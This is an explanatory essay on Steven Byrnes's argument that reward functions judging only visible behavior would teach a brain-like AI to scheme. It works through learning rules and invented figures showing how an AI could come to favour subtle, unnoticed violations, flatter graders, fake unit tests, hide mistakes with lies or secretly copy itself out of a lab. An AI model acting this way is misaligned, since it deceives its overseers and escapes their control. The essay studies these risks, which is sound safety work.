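# Behaviorist and non-behaviorist reward functions for brain-like general AI

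## Reward, value and planning in a brain-like AI

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system using a reward function, a rule that turns what happens into a number. The system changes itself to earn higher numbers in future. Whether the number depends only on what the system does, or also on what it is thinking at the time, may matter for the safety of advanced AI.

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Steven Byrnes argues that ordinary reward functions would eventually make a capable AI want to deceive its overseers whenever it could get away with it. He calls these functions "behaviorist" because they depend only on visible behavior and the state of the world. His argument is about a kind of AI that nobody has built, one that learns and plans much as he thinks the human brain does. It depends on how rewards shape what such an agent wants, which happens less directly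 than one might expect.

### Judging a plan before acting on it

The reward function is the rule that scores what happens. A designer writes it for a computer program, while an animal gets it from its genome, which makes pain bad and eating when hungry good, for example. The agent also learns a world model, which represents how things are and what its actions would cause (if I jump in the lake, I will get wet), and a value function, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. Researchers call the value function the critic and the part of the agent that comes up with actions the actor, so this family of designs is called "actor-critic". When the agent also uses a world model to think ahead, the design is "model-based" as well.

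Reward and value differ mostly in timing. In *Big picture of motivation*, the sixth part of his *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, Byrnes describes someone who thinks of going to the gym and then wonders about going to the café instead. The person imagines each trip in turn, and the thought that seems better stays in mind and begins to control behavior. Neither trip has produced a reward yet, so the choice depends on the value function's estimate for each one, which comes from earlier visits. If the person goes to the café, the reward arrives there, and if the coffee is terrible the estimate will be lower next time.

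Byrnes thinks the two thoughts have to come one after the other, because each is a pattern of activity across much of the cortex and both would need the same neurons. He expects the same of simpler animals. Rats at a fork in a maze seem to mentally run through both routes in turn before choosing, judging by recordings of hippocampal neurons that Johnson and Redish published in 2007.

Byrnes argues in *Self-dialogue* (2025), a long debate between his own optimistic and pessimistic sides, that an agent wants and tries to do whatever its value function rates highly, and that the reward function affects this only through past learning. Writing a good reward function therefore does not directly set the agent's goals, and the reward function cannot veto a bad plan the first time the agent thinks of it. For most plans this hardly matters, because the agent tries the plan, gets a poor score and learns.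 In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes names two cases where it matters a lot because a bad score would come too late. In one, the agent copies itself out of the laboratory, and in the other, it edits its own reward function.

The world model and the value function also learn from different things. Byrnes writes in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that being told the capital of Uganda is Kampala changes your picture of the world but not your desires, whereas trying a new activity and finding it very pleasant gives you a new desire. Facts can still change behavior. For example, someone who hears that the café has closed will stay away but like coffee as much as before. An observer who saw only the behavior might think the person's taste had changed. Similarly, when an AI stops misbehaving after a punishment, its overseers may not know whether it stopped wanting to misbehave or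 learned something about when it gets caught.

### How reward shapes value

The standard account of how experience changes the value function is temporal-difference learning. Its update rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the present situation, and V(s) is the agent's current estimate of the future reward from it. The agent receives a reward r as it moves to the next situation, s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less than immediate reward. The bracketed term is the prediction error, which is what the agent received, plus what it now expects, minus what it expected before. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error goes into the new estimate.

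In lecture slides, de Font Reaulx illustrates a simplified version of the rule, without α or γ, using a mouse that hears a sound and then receives cheese worth a reward of 1. If nothing else of interest follows the cheese, so that V(s′) is 0, one piece raises the sound's value from 0 to 1. With α = 0.5, the mouse learns more gradually.

| Pairing of sound and cheese | Value before | Prediction error | Value after |
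|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

Each pairing closes half of the remaining gap, and after ten the value is about 0.999. By then the mouse already expects the cheese, so it learns almost nothing from getting it.

Neuroscientists take the rule seriously partly because some brain cells behave as if they compute its prediction error. Teaching slides from Princeton University (2025) summarize the recordings, which go back to work by Schultz and colleagues in 1997. Dopamine neurons fire strongly at an unexpected reward. Once a cue reliably predicts the reward, they fire at the cue instead, and if the reward then fails to come, their firing drops. The size of the response is nearly linear in the prediction error, except that firing cannot fall very far because these cells fire little to begin with.

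The term γV(s′) lets a situation gain value from the one that follows it. Suppose a light now always comes on just before the sound, with no cheese in between, and γ = 0.9. The light leads to a situation worth about 1, so the first error is 0.9 and the light's value rises to 0.45. With repetition it approaches 0.9, even though the light never brings cheese directly. In the same way, an intermediate step in a plan can come to seem good to an agent. A brain-like agent's "situation" includes whatever it is thinking, so a thought or an intention can gain value just as a sound can.

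The link with reward doesn't have to be perfect either. In *Self-dialogue*, Byrnes describes an urge to pull out his phone and check whether anyone has liked his posts, which persists even though most of the time nobody has. The rule predicts this, because if a reward of 1 follows a cue one time in four, the cue's value goes up and down around 0.25 and stays well above zero.

A cue that is present when reward comes gains value only to the extent that the reward was not already predicted. The usual rule for several cues at once is the older Rescorla-Wagner rule from psychology, which adds up the values of all the cues present and changes each one in proportion to the shared error. Suppose that after the mouse's ten pairings, when the sound has a value of 0.999, a light comes on together with the sound and cheese follows as always. The combined prediction is 0.999, so the error is about 0.001.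 The light and the sound each gain half of that, roughly 0.0005, which leaves no error on the next trial. The light's value would then stay the same through a thousand more pairings with cheese, even though the light is now as reliable a sign of cheese as the sound. If the two cues had appeared together from the start, the first error would have been 1 and each would have gained 0.5.

Psychologists call this blocking. Its strength depends on how much the agent has already learned. If the light is added after only three pairings, when the sound has reached 0.875, the light ends up at 0.0625. The order in which an agent learns things can therefore affect what it comes to value, because a cue that already predicts the reward leaves almost no prediction error to drive learning about a later cue. Blocking lasts only while the old prediction stays accurate. If the cheese got bigger on the day the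 light first appeared, there would be an error again, and the light would gain some of the added value.

### What Byrnes means by brain-like AGI

Byrnes uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean an AI that can do impressive things such as inventing technologies and carrying out complex projects. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, which announces a revised edition of his series, gives the example of founding a company and growing it, over years, to a billion dollars of annual revenue with no human help. A brain-like AGI would do such things using learning and planning methods similar to those of the human brain. No such system exists, and Byrnes calls the algorithm it would run "yet-to-be-invented". When pressed for a date, he guesses 5 to 25 years, but says it could take more or less time.

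Byrnes expects brain-like AI to use actor-critic, model-based reinforcement learning because he thinks the brain already does, in a deliberately minimal sense of those terms. A child who touches a hot stove probably won't do it again. That is reinforcement learning in the sense psychologists have used since Edward Thorndike's 1898 "law of effect", the principle that animals repeat what turns out well and drop what turns out badly. The child can also predict what touching the stove would do and use that prediction to stay away from it. Learning from consequences turns innate drives into explicit wants, such as hunger into a wish for lunch at a particular restaurant, and planning turns that wish into a walk to the bus stop. Byrnes thinks the brain's algorithm probably doesn't match any in today's textbooks.

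*Two subsystems*, the third part of the series, divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. It describes the Learning Subsystem as more than 90 percent of the brain, including the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. This subsystem "learns from scratch", meaning that, like a neural network that starts from random numbers, it produces nothing useful until experience has shaped it. The Steering Subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired. It contains the instincts and issues the rewards.

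Byrnes places the actor and the world model together, roughly in the cortex, in a system he calls the Thought Generator. The critic is one of perhaps hundreds or thousands of learned predictors, mostly in and around the striatum, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each learns to predict one signal from the Steering Subsystem, such as a sweet taste, goosebumps or tears. When a person thinks "I'm going to eat candy right now", the relevant predictor can predict sweetness from the thought alone. The critic predicts how good or bad a thought is overall, which Byrnes calls its valence.

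In Byrnes's model of the brain, value does not always come first and reward afterwards, because the Steering Subsystem can either accept the critic's guess about a thought or override it with its own. His example is the so-called Dead Sea Salt Experiment, in which salt-deprived animals expected a taste they had learned to dislike. The critic guessed that the taste would be bad, but another predictor forecast salt, and the Steering Subsystem, which registers what the body lacks, marked the prospect as very good. The animals therefore wanted the salt before they tasted it again. Textbook reinforcement learning usually makes reward depend on the state of the world and the action taken, but Byrnes holds that in the brain it also depends on what the animal is thinking. He bases his distinction between behaviorist and non-behaviorist rewards on this difference.

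Somebody therefore has to specify the AI's reward function. Byrnes points out that MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model, would make random moves forever if its reward function always returned zero, and would never start to pursue justice. He infers that human compassion must also trace back to something in the innate reward function. This inference is good if the cortex starts out blank, but weaker if evolution built some concerns into it.

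Researchers disagree about whether the cortex starts out blank. Byrnes counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly as a likely ally. He lists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Joshua Tenenbaum among those who would probably reject the idea, since they think the cortex has innate, specialized machinery. A sympathetic essay in Asterisk calls the theory "far from validated in its details". The best support the essay offers for the two-part division is a 2023 paper in *Nature* by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This would be expected if detailed evolved instructions were concentrated there, but it is little evidence about how rewards work.

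The neuroscientist Eli Sennesh objects to calling the brain a reinforcement learner, according to Byrnes's summary of an argument between them, which Sennesh has not necessarily endorsed. Sennesh's first objection is that the term suggests reward comes from the environment, when the brain has to make the signal internally. His second is that it suggests the brain maximizes a sum of future rewards, discounted by a fixed fraction for each step into the future. Byrnes replies that everyone in AI would call the brain's algorithm reinforcement learning if it turned up on GitHub, and that psychologists used the term first. He is still willing to say "Bellman-solving system" when talking to Sennesh, after the equation that relates the value of a situation to the reward and value that follow it.

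The first complaint seems mostly a matter of wording, because Byrnes agrees that the brain makes its own reward. The second is more substantial. Using the discount γ in the update rule presupposes the kind of sum that Sennesh doubts, so the numbers above may be wrong for real brains. But a system that solves Bellman's equation still learns estimates from experience and uses them to choose actions, and Byrnes's argument depends on little more than that.

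A more basic doubt is whether anyone will build AGI this way. Many AI researchers think large language models can reach AGI without continual learning or a separate world model, and the Asterisk essay concedes that if they are right, Byrnes's picture of the brain has little relevance to AI safety. Byrnes expects language models to fall short.

### Specification gaming, goal misgeneralization and scheming

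Specification gaming, or reward hacking, is earning reward in a way the designer did not intend. Suppose a reward function gives a coding AI points for passing unit tests, which are small automatic checks on whether a program works. The AI can earn the same points by writing a working program or by replacing the tests with code that always reports success. The fault here is in the reward function, which gives a high score to an action its designer would have scored badly.

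Goal misgeneralization is a fault in what the agent learned. Its motivation matches the reward in familiar situations but not in new ones. Byrnes's favorite example is that many people refuse ever to try a highly addictive drug. Taking the drug would produce a very high reward, but the value function rates the plan as bad, so the person never takes the drug and the reward never changes their mind. Some people with an addiction go further and take a medicine such as naltrexone, which in effect edits the reward function to match their values. Byrnes grants that the example is odd because this behavior seems admirable, but he asks the reader to consider it from the position of the reward function's designer, whose agent now avoids the experiences that would have corrected it.

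Byrnes uses "scheming" to mean pretending to be docile and cooperative while secretly looking for opportunities to escape control or do something very dangerous. His standard example is an AI in a laboratory that wants to copy itself onto the internet, where the copy could gain money and power by any means available and use them to help the original. The AI says it wouldn't do this when asked, and its developers cannot tell whether it is lying. Because the definition depends on what the AI wants and would do given the chance, an AI that behaves perfectly for as long as it runs, only because it never finds an opportunity, is still scheming.

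## What makes a reward function behaviorist

A reward function that takes only an AI's behavior as input gives the same reward to a schemer and an honest agent that behave identically, just as an overseer who watches only what an AI does cannot tell them apart.

Byrnes distinguishes rewards that depend only on visible actions and the state of the world from rewards that also depend on the agent's thoughts. To write this in symbols, let s be the state of the world before the agent acts, a the visible action, s′ the state afterwards, and z the agent's internal activations, the pattern of activity that makes up its thoughts.

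Behaviorist: r = R(s, a, s′)

Non-behaviorist: r = R(s, a, s′, z)

If z appears in the formula but changing it never changes r, the reward is still behaviorist.

Suppose two AIs each tell an engineer that a bridge is safe, and it is. The first AI believes what it said. The second thinks the bridge will collapse and wants the engineer to be on it when it does. The values of s, a and s′ are the same for both, so a behaviorist reward function has to give them the same reward. A function that also takes z as an input could give the first AI +1 and the second −1.

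The notation R(s, a, s′) doesn't always show whether a reward function is behaviorist, because any reward can be written that way if s includes the agent's activations. In *The technical alignment problem*, the tenth part of his series, Byrnes complains that the standard formal frameworks don't acknowledge non-behaviorist rewards. He seems right about how researchers use those frameworks, in which the state normally describes a world outside the agent, but the mathematics doesn't require that.

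An agent whose program involves no randomness creates a similar loophole, because somebody with a copy of its starting program and a complete log of its observations could work out its thoughts, z. In practice, then, a reward function is non-behaviorist if it takes the agent's activations as input when it runs, and behaviorist if it uses only a record of actions and events.

Byrnes took the name from behaviorism, a school of psychology from the early and middle twentieth century that he says "rejected all discussion of thoughts, feelings, etc." He admits that this is a caricature. For example, Clark Hull, one of the most influential behaviorists, explained behavior by internal drives such as hunger and thirst. The label applies only to the reward function. An agent that learns from behaviorist rewards can still have elaborate beliefs and plans, and Byrnes's argument about scheming assumes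 that it does.

### Game scores, graders and measured outcomes

Almost every reward function in the research literature is behaviorist. *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* describes two traditions, one of which produced the programs that learned to play Atari games and Go. In that tradition, the designer rewards the agent for reaching a chosen outcome, such as a high score or a win, and hopes that a well-chosen outcome will produce a well-behaved agent.

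In the other tradition, engineers train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge a language model's responses, and the engineers train a second neural network, the reward model, to predict those judgments. The reward model then scores new responses, so a person doesn't have to read each one. The engineers hope that enough careful labels of good and bad behavior will produce a well-behaved chatbot.

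A reward model has its own internal activations, but these don't make the reward non-behaviorist, because z refers to the model in training. The reward model scores the text that the language model writes, so two language models that give the same answer to the same question get the same score, even if only one of them represents the answer internally as false. The same is true when a program checks the answer to a math problem or runs unit tests on code.

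Game-playing agents became much less prominent when language models arrived. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes counts himself among a small group, including Yann LeCun, Rich Sutton and David Silver, who expect AI research to return to such agents. Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, and Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players.

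In their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience", Silver and Sutton propose that AI agents learn mostly from long experience of acting in the world, with "grounded" rewards. A grounded reward is based on the measured consequences of an action, whereas a typical chatbot reward is based on someone's opinion of the action before its consequences are known. A health assistant's reward could combine the user's heart rate, hours of sleep and number of steps, and the reward for an agent working on climate change could depend on measured carbon dioxide levels. Human feedback can be grounded too, for example when a user bakes a cake from the agent's recipe and reports how it tasted.

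This would be a big change from scoring text, since eloquent writing won't change a carbon dioxide sensor's reading. But the rewards would still be behaviorist, because heart rates, gas levels and cakes are all part of the state of the world. So is the user's enjoyment of the cake, because it is internal to the user and not to the agent.

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes agrees with the essay that powerful future AI will probably consist of reinforcement learning agents, but strongly disagrees that anyone knows how to make them care about human welfare. One difficulty is that the reward depends on a measurement of the outcome, not the outcome itself. If a wearable tracker supplies the step count, the AI could raise its reward by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker.

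### Curiosity

The best-known exception is curiosity. In the usual version, the agent predicts what it will observe next, and its reward is the size of its mistake:

r = ‖ŝ′ − s′‖²

Here s′ is what the agent observes after acting, ŝ′ is what its world model predicted, and the double bars stand for the distance between them. Designers usually add this curiosity reward to the ordinary reward, with a weight that sets how much it counts. It is non-behaviorist because it depends on the prediction ŝ′, which is inside the agent as part of z. It measures surprise about the world, whereas the prediction error in temporal-difference learning measures surprise about reward.

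Suppose an agent's reward is its squared prediction error, and it opens a door and finds a lit room. Its world model predicted a brightness of 0 and the true brightness is 1, so the reward is 1. If learning halves the error each time, the prediction on the second visit is 0.5 and the reward is 0.25, and on the third visit the reward is 0.0625. The reward falls because the agent's expectation has changed, even though the door, the action and the room are the same. Eventually, opening some other door gives a higher reward.

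Curiosity helped an AI agent play Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has to climb and jump through a long sequence of obstacles before scoring any points. An agent that begins by moving at random almost never gets that far. DeepMind's 2015 game-playing program did better than people at many Atari games but scored zero on this one. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI beat the average human score without showing their agent any human play. They rewarded it for reaching screens on which a small network did badly at predicting the output of another network with fixed random settings. The prediction errors were large on unfamiliar screens and shrank on familiar ones.

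The odd choice of target was partly a response to a known weakness of plain curiosity. An agent facing a television that shows random static can never predict the next picture, so it would keep earning reward for watching.

Byrnes classes curiosity and novelty rewards as non-behaviorist, which is a little loose. Some novelty rewards depend only on visit counts, such as a reward of 1/√N on the Nth visit to a place. An observer could calculate that reward from a log of the agent's visits, without knowing what the agent expects. OpenAI's reward is somewhere between behaviorist and non-behaviorist, because its prediction network learned from the agent's screens but did not help choose the agent's moves.

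Byrnes thinks that curiosity makes alignment harder, even though a brain-like AI may need it to become capable. A curious agent may satisfy its curiosity at the expense of things people care about much more. His extreme example is an AI so interested in the digits of π that it wipes out humanity to make room for more supercomputers. He expects designers could switch curiosity off once the AI was intelligent enough, and that this would eventually make it more capable. But they might have to find the right moment by trial and error, using AIs that could already be trying to deceive them. In a comment under *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, he adds that his pessimistic argument applies "perfectly well" to curiosity. A reward that depends on thoughts can therefore be as dangerous as one that doesn't, so designers have to consider which thoughts it rewards.

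### Earlier versions of the idea

Psychologists studied curiosity as a motive long before Byrnes distinguished behaviorist from non-behaviorist reward functions. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues trace the term "intrinsically motivated" to a 1950 paper by Harry Harlow, whose rhesus monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles with no outside reward. Other experimenters found that hungry rats would sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating.

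Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution built curiosity in as a reward of its own. Another explanation was that exploring had become attractive because it had led to food, much as the sound in the previous section gained value from the cheese. But children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned such a connection. Exploration also keeps its appeal without any further pairing with food, whereas a learned reward fades unless the pairing continues. Singh and colleagues credit Jürgen Schmidhuber with first suggesting the computer version, in which a designer writes a special reward function for curiosity and then uses ordinary reinforcement learning.

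Singh and colleagues found no sharp line between intrinsic rewards, like those for play, and extrinsic ones, like those for food. Every reward signal in an animal comes from inside the animal, so the signal's location doesn't separate them. In computer experiments, they searched for the reward functions that would best serve an agent's evolutionary success, and the results suggested a continuum. This doesn't undermine Byrnes's distinction, which depends on the reward's inputs, not on where the signal comes from. The two distinctions also divide rewards differently. A reward for playing with a ball seems intrinsic, but it would be behaviorist if a camera could supply everything the calculation needs.

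Bill Hibbard proposed something closer to a reward for beliefs in his 2012 paper on model-based utility functions. Other researchers had described agents that would fake their sensory input rather than achieve anything, because their goals concerned only what they sensed. To avoid this, Hibbard defined the agent's goals in terms of its learned model of the world. For example, a heating system with the goal of a warm house would gain nothing by tampering with its thermometer, because its model would still represent the house as cold. The scheme is non-behaviorist by the definition above because the score depends on the agent's beliefs, but the goal is still about the outside world, and the score doesn't depend on the agent's motives.

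### Hard cases

Suppose an agent gets +1 whenever somebody presses a red button. This reward depends only on the state of the world, so it is behaviorist. Now suppose the person at the button watches a display of the agent's activations and presses the button only when the agent seems honest. The button still sends the same signal, but the agent's thoughts now affect the reward. It makes sense to count the person as part of the reward function and call that function non-behaviorist.

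A reward for eating when hungry is behaviorist, because hunger is a state of the body rather than a thought. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Walton and Bogacz, 2022) points out that an animal's reward function can vary a lot with the state of its body, and that food is a much bigger reward for a hungry animal. Singh and colleagues divide an animal's environment into an external part and an internal part, and the internal part includes bodily systems outside the agent that learns and decides. The stomach is therefore part of the agent's environment, although "externally visible" is a strange description of it. The same is true of the battery of a robot that earns reward for recharging when its power is low, so that reward is behaviorist too.

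The salt-deprived animals in the previous section are different, because the prospect of salt became appealing before they tasted it again. Their need for salt is behaviorist in the same way as hunger, but a reward triggered by the thought of salt is not.

A thought can also cause disgust. Somebody enjoys a green drink, then learns that human flesh was an ingredient and is disgusted, though the drink is the same. Although a behaviorist reward function could detect the news as an external event, the same words would have no effect in a language the person didn't understand. The person could also work out the truth an hour later by putting two clues together, without any external event at that moment. Byrnes treats disgust as a non-behaviorist reward.

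A genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will come to represent what, so it may seem odd that it could write a reward function for thoughts. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes addresses this with the example of a spider. A hardwired circuit can detect a big spider in view, but not one somewhere behind the sofa. If reward depended on that circuit alone, a person could feel better by closing their eyes, and would eventually learn that unseen spiders are fine.

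Byrnes proposes that the brain also has a learned predictor that feeds into the reward. It learns when a spider is in view, and then also responds to thoughts that resemble seeing one. The thought of the hidden spider therefore produces a real negative reward, and the fear lasts. He calls this upstream generalization, because it happens before the reward signal, and he thinks that human social drives depend on it.

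Chatbot reward models also learn from examples and generalize to new ones, but only from text to other text, so they are still behaviorist.

Written reasoning is harder to classify. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and a grader could score that reasoning too. Strictly speaking, this is a behaviorist reward, because the reasoning is visible text, like the answer. But the model also uses that text to work out what to write next, so some of its thinking takes place there. If the model could reach the same answer without writing down its real reasons, a reward for honest-looking reasoning might improve the writing without changing the thinking.

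A reward is clearly non-behaviorist if it uses a probe, a small classifier that detects a property such as deception from a network's activations. Byrnes suggests something similar in *The technical alignment problem*, where an interpretability system (a tool for working out what a network is representing) examines the agent's thoughts and directly influences its reward. He adds that many such plans would still fail.

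A probe that only alerts the engineers does not change the reward. But engineers could use the probe to choose which answers a person checks, and have that person score each one based only on the answer itself. Each score would then be a judgment of visible behavior, but a lie that the probe missed would go unpunished, so the average reward would depend on the agent's activations.

The value function also responds to thoughts, and every planning agent of the kind Byrnes describes has one. He imagines walking toward a door. The plan seems bad if he expects a swarm of angry bees on the other side and good if he expects his best friend, though the door and the walk are the same. Byrnes thinks such an agent can still have a behaviorist reward, because the value function adds no new ground truth about what is good. The bees seem bad because the reward function makes pain bad. An agent that learns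 only from a game score still has a behaviorist reward, even if it thinks through hundreds of plans before each move.

The difference is subtler in Byrnes's model of the brain, where the critic and the disgust predictor are both learned systems that respond to thoughts. It lies in how the Steering Subsystem uses their outputs. When the Steering Subsystem accepts the critic's guess, the agent learns nothing new about what is good, but when it responds to the disgust predictor by issuing its own reward, the critic can learn from that reward.

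Rewards for thoughts also make it harder to separate specification gaming from goal misgeneralization. With a behaviorist reward, a designer can ask separately whether an action got the right score and whether the agent learned the right motivation. But if a probe rewards an agent for sincerely trying to help and the agent's action turns out to be harmful, the score is right for the thought but wrong for the action. Byrnes still uses the two categories for behaviorist rewards but finds them much less useful when the reward is for thoughts.

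## The argument that behaviorist rewards lead to scheming

Overseers can punish an AI only for the lies they notice, so a penalty for lying produces the same rewards as a penalty for getting caught lying. Byrnes argues that a brain-like AI would learn to avoid getting caught but have no aversion to lying itself. He developed the argument in *Self-dialogue* in February 2025, then published a version about a fifth as long that July, *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*.

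The dialogue ends with a four-step outline. Splitting its second step, about the mistakes that graders make, in two gives five premises:

1. Rewards that ignore an agent's motives produce an agent that cares about external things and not about its own motives. (Empirical: a claim about how agents learn.)
2. Overseers will not catch every violation of the rules, and an agent learns the rules partly by breaking them. (Empirical.)
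3. The rewards therefore favor "follow the rules" inconsistently and "follow the rules unless nobody will notice" consistently, so value moves to the policy with the exception. (Arithmetic, plus the empirical assumption that the agent can tell which violations people will notice.)
4. The agent generalizes from small unnoticed violations to large hidden plans, such as secretly copying itself out of the laboratory. (Empirical, and the least certain.)
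5. The agent would therefore want to carry out such a plan if it were sure of success. (This follows from the other premises if nothing else the agent wants outweighs it.)

Nobody has tested the empirical premises on a brain-like AGI, because none exists.

### Motives that make no difference to the reward

Suppose an AI gets a reward for saying X, and at first it says X only when it fully believes it. Byrnes argues that it will sooner or later say X while 95 percent sure and get the same reward, then do so while 90 percent sure, and so on. Eventually the AI will learn from experience that saying X earns the reward whether or not it believes X.

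The learning rule for several cues at once, which explained blocking in the mouse example, gives this result. In this example, saying X and believing X are two cues, and the learning rate is 0.5. The AI has always done both together, so each cue has a value of 0.5 and together they correctly predict a reward of 1. To keep the numbers simple, the AI now alternates between saying X without believing it and saying X sincerely.

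| Statement | Predicted reward | Prediction error | Value of saying X | Value of believing X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Insincere | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Sincere | 1.25 | −0.25 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Insincere | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.813 | 0.375 |
| Sincere | 1.188 | −0.188 | 0.719 | 0.281 |

Each pair of statements removes a quarter of the value that believing X still has. After ten pairs, that value is about 0.03, and nearly all the value belongs to saying X. A statement made with 95 percent confidence is nearly sincere, so it would teach the AI much less than an outright lie, but it would push the values in the same direction.

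This happens only if the AI sometimes says things it doesn't fully believe. Otherwise, both values would stay at 0.5. Byrnes replies that never having a slightly less sincere thought is much harder than never smoking a cigarette. That seems right for gradual changes in confidence, but it is less obvious for a deliberate lie, which an agent could notice and avoid.

The optimistic side of the dialogue objects that none of this amounts to scheming. An agent that simply likes doing helpful things, for no deeper reason, might be good enough. The pessimistic side answers that helpfulness is partly a state of mind, and that the rewards will not track helpful actions perfectly because the people giving them make mistakes. The first answer is weak, since a helpful action is still helpful without the right state of mind, so the argument depends on the second.

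### Violations that nobody notices

Overseers will almost certainly miss some violations. They might catch every attempt to escape from the laboratory, since such attempts are rare and dramatic, but Byrnes is concerned with a much larger class of behavior. It includes flattering the grader, describing a result in a slightly misleading way, and leaving out a problem that was barely worth mentioning. Overseers would have to judge all of these correctly too, and reasonable people often disagree about whether they are wrong.

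The claim that an agent has to break rules to learn them is more specific to brain-like AI. Byrnes calls this "the first-person problem". Before any further training, a language model produces whatever text it predicts a person would write, so it can behave politely without having been rewarded for it. Byrnes thinks brains don't work this way. A child who hears somebody speak learns to predict sounds, but this doesn't tell the child which muscles to move. Children do imitate people, but on his account they do it because they want to, and that desire comes from past rewards. A brain-like AI would similarly have to try things and see how they turned out.

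Designers could reduce the number of early violations, for example by first rewarding the AI for following rules in thousands of easy cases. This would be of limited help, because an AI that has never broken a rule hasn't learned from experience how much reward breaking one earns. The argument requires only that the AI breaks some rules unnoticed and earns more reward by doing so, not that it learns every rule by breaking it.

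### When breaking the rules pays

Suppose that, relative to following the rules, a violation earns the AI +1 if the overseers miss it and −10 if they catch it. The overseers catch 90 percent of crude violations and 2 percent of subtle ones. These figures are invented, but similar ones would illustrate the same point.

| Violation | Chance of getting caught | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Crude | 90% | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8.9 |
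| Subtle | 2% | 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−10) = +0.78 |

If an AI has only one concept, "violation", and has tried equal numbers of crude and subtle violations, its average reward for them is −4.06, so it avoids them all. The overseers wanted this result, but it depends on the AI failing to notice the difference between the two kinds. If the overseers do exactly the same thing with an AI that has separate concepts for crude and subtle violations, it avoids the crude ones and seeks out the subtle ones.

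Prediction errors would push an AI from one concept toward two. If it expects −4.06 from every violation, subtle ones turn out better than expected by 4.84 on average, and crude ones turn out worse by the same amount. These errors cancel out if the AI can't tell the two kinds apart. But if its world model represents a feature that goes with subtle violations, such as the fact that no log records the action, that feature gains value because it is present when the average error is positive. With the two-cue rule, "violation" settles at a value around −8.9 and "unlogged" around +9.68, which add up to 0.78. Blocking wouldn't prevent this, because the old prediction was wrong.

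Byrnes expects a capable AI to find such features, because its rewards depend heavily on whether it gets caught, and so it would learn a lot about what gets it caught. It wouldn't have to start with an explicit thought such as "nobody will find out". He compares this to eating twenty foods with cashews, enjoying them all, and soon noticing that you love cashews. An AI could likewise start out liking various unrelated actions and later notice that they were all actions the overseers missed.

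A bigger penalty would help, but only up to a point. If p is the chance of getting caught and L is the size of the penalty, then a violation has a negative expected value when

(1 − p) − pL < 0, which means L > (1 − p)/p

For the crude violation, any penalty above 0.11 is enough. For the subtle one, the penalty has to be above 49, and that rises to 999 if the chance of getting caught is one in a thousand. The threshold grows without limit as that chance falls toward zero. With the penalty fixed at 10, violations have a positive expected reward whenever the chance of getting caught is below one in eleven, or about 9 percent.

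Very large penalties also make the overseers' mistakes more harmful. If overseers wrongly punish one in a hundred harmless actions that look suspicious, a penalty of 49 reduces the AI's reward by an average of 0.49 each time it takes such an action. It would learn to avoid many useful actions.

The example also depends on the violation earning more reward than honest work. If the unnoticed violation earned the same, its expected value would be 0.02 × (−10) = −0.2, and the AI would learn to avoid even subtle violations. The argument therefore covers only violations that raise the score. In an earlier essay, *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes describes how a violation could do this. An AI gains a little money, influence or computing power in a way it shouldn't, nobody notices, and the extra resources help it do its task better. The overseers reward the better result, which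 also reinforces the violation. The AI then does it more often and more skillfully.

An AI with a single concept of violations might never learn that subtle ones are rewarded, because it avoids all violations and so rarely tries a subtle one. In this example, its average reward for violations would become positive only if more than about 92 percent of the ones it had tried were subtle. The outcome therefore depends a lot on how an agent explores and how readily it settles for a simple rule. Byrnes's premise is strongest for an AI that tries many things and makes fine distinctions between them, which is also the kind of AI that would be most useful.

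### From small violations to a secret copy

So far, the AI has learned to like violations such as flattery and misleading descriptions. Byrnes claims that it would also like the idea of secretly copying itself onto the internet, although it has never done anything similar. In a comment under *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, he compares the AI to a small child who enjoys climbing hills and play structures. The child says he would like to climb the biggest mountain in the world or go to outer space, and he means it. He can't act on these wishes, but it would be very hard to stop him from having them, because somebody would have to follow him around and keep him off every hill and tree. Byrnes thinks overseers would likewise have to make sure that the AI never got a reward for breaking the spirit of a rule.

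The comparison illustrates how a desire can extend far beyond anything that produced a reward. But hills and space obviously have height in common, while flattering a grader and escaping from a laboratory have less in common. An AI might classify both as rule-breaking that nobody notices. But an AI that had learned to like "remarks that please the user" would have earned the same rewards for flattery, and that desire would give it no particular reason to escape. The rewards alone don't determine which of these concepts the AI will learn.

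Byrnes connects small violations with large ones in two ways. First, the AI can plan, so it can work out that a copy of itself would be useful before it has ever made one. Second, small and large violations lie on a continuous range. He writes that sycophancy "blurs into" manipulation and then into mind control, and that failing to mention something of borderline importance leads by small steps to covering one's tracks.

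Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher quoted in *Self-dialogue*, has argued that an AI that starts out honest and changes gradually along this path would have to get through a range of behavior that its overseers punish. Suppose you ask an AI to clean your house and it breaks a valuable vase. It could tell you, clean up without mentioning it, make a weak attempt to hide the evidence, which you would probably see through, or buy an identical vase and tell an elaborate set of lies. In the last case you would notice nothing and give it the best score of all. Telling you would also score well, but the options in between would score badly. With the figures above, a weak attempt at hiding that the overseers catch half the time would be worth −4.5.

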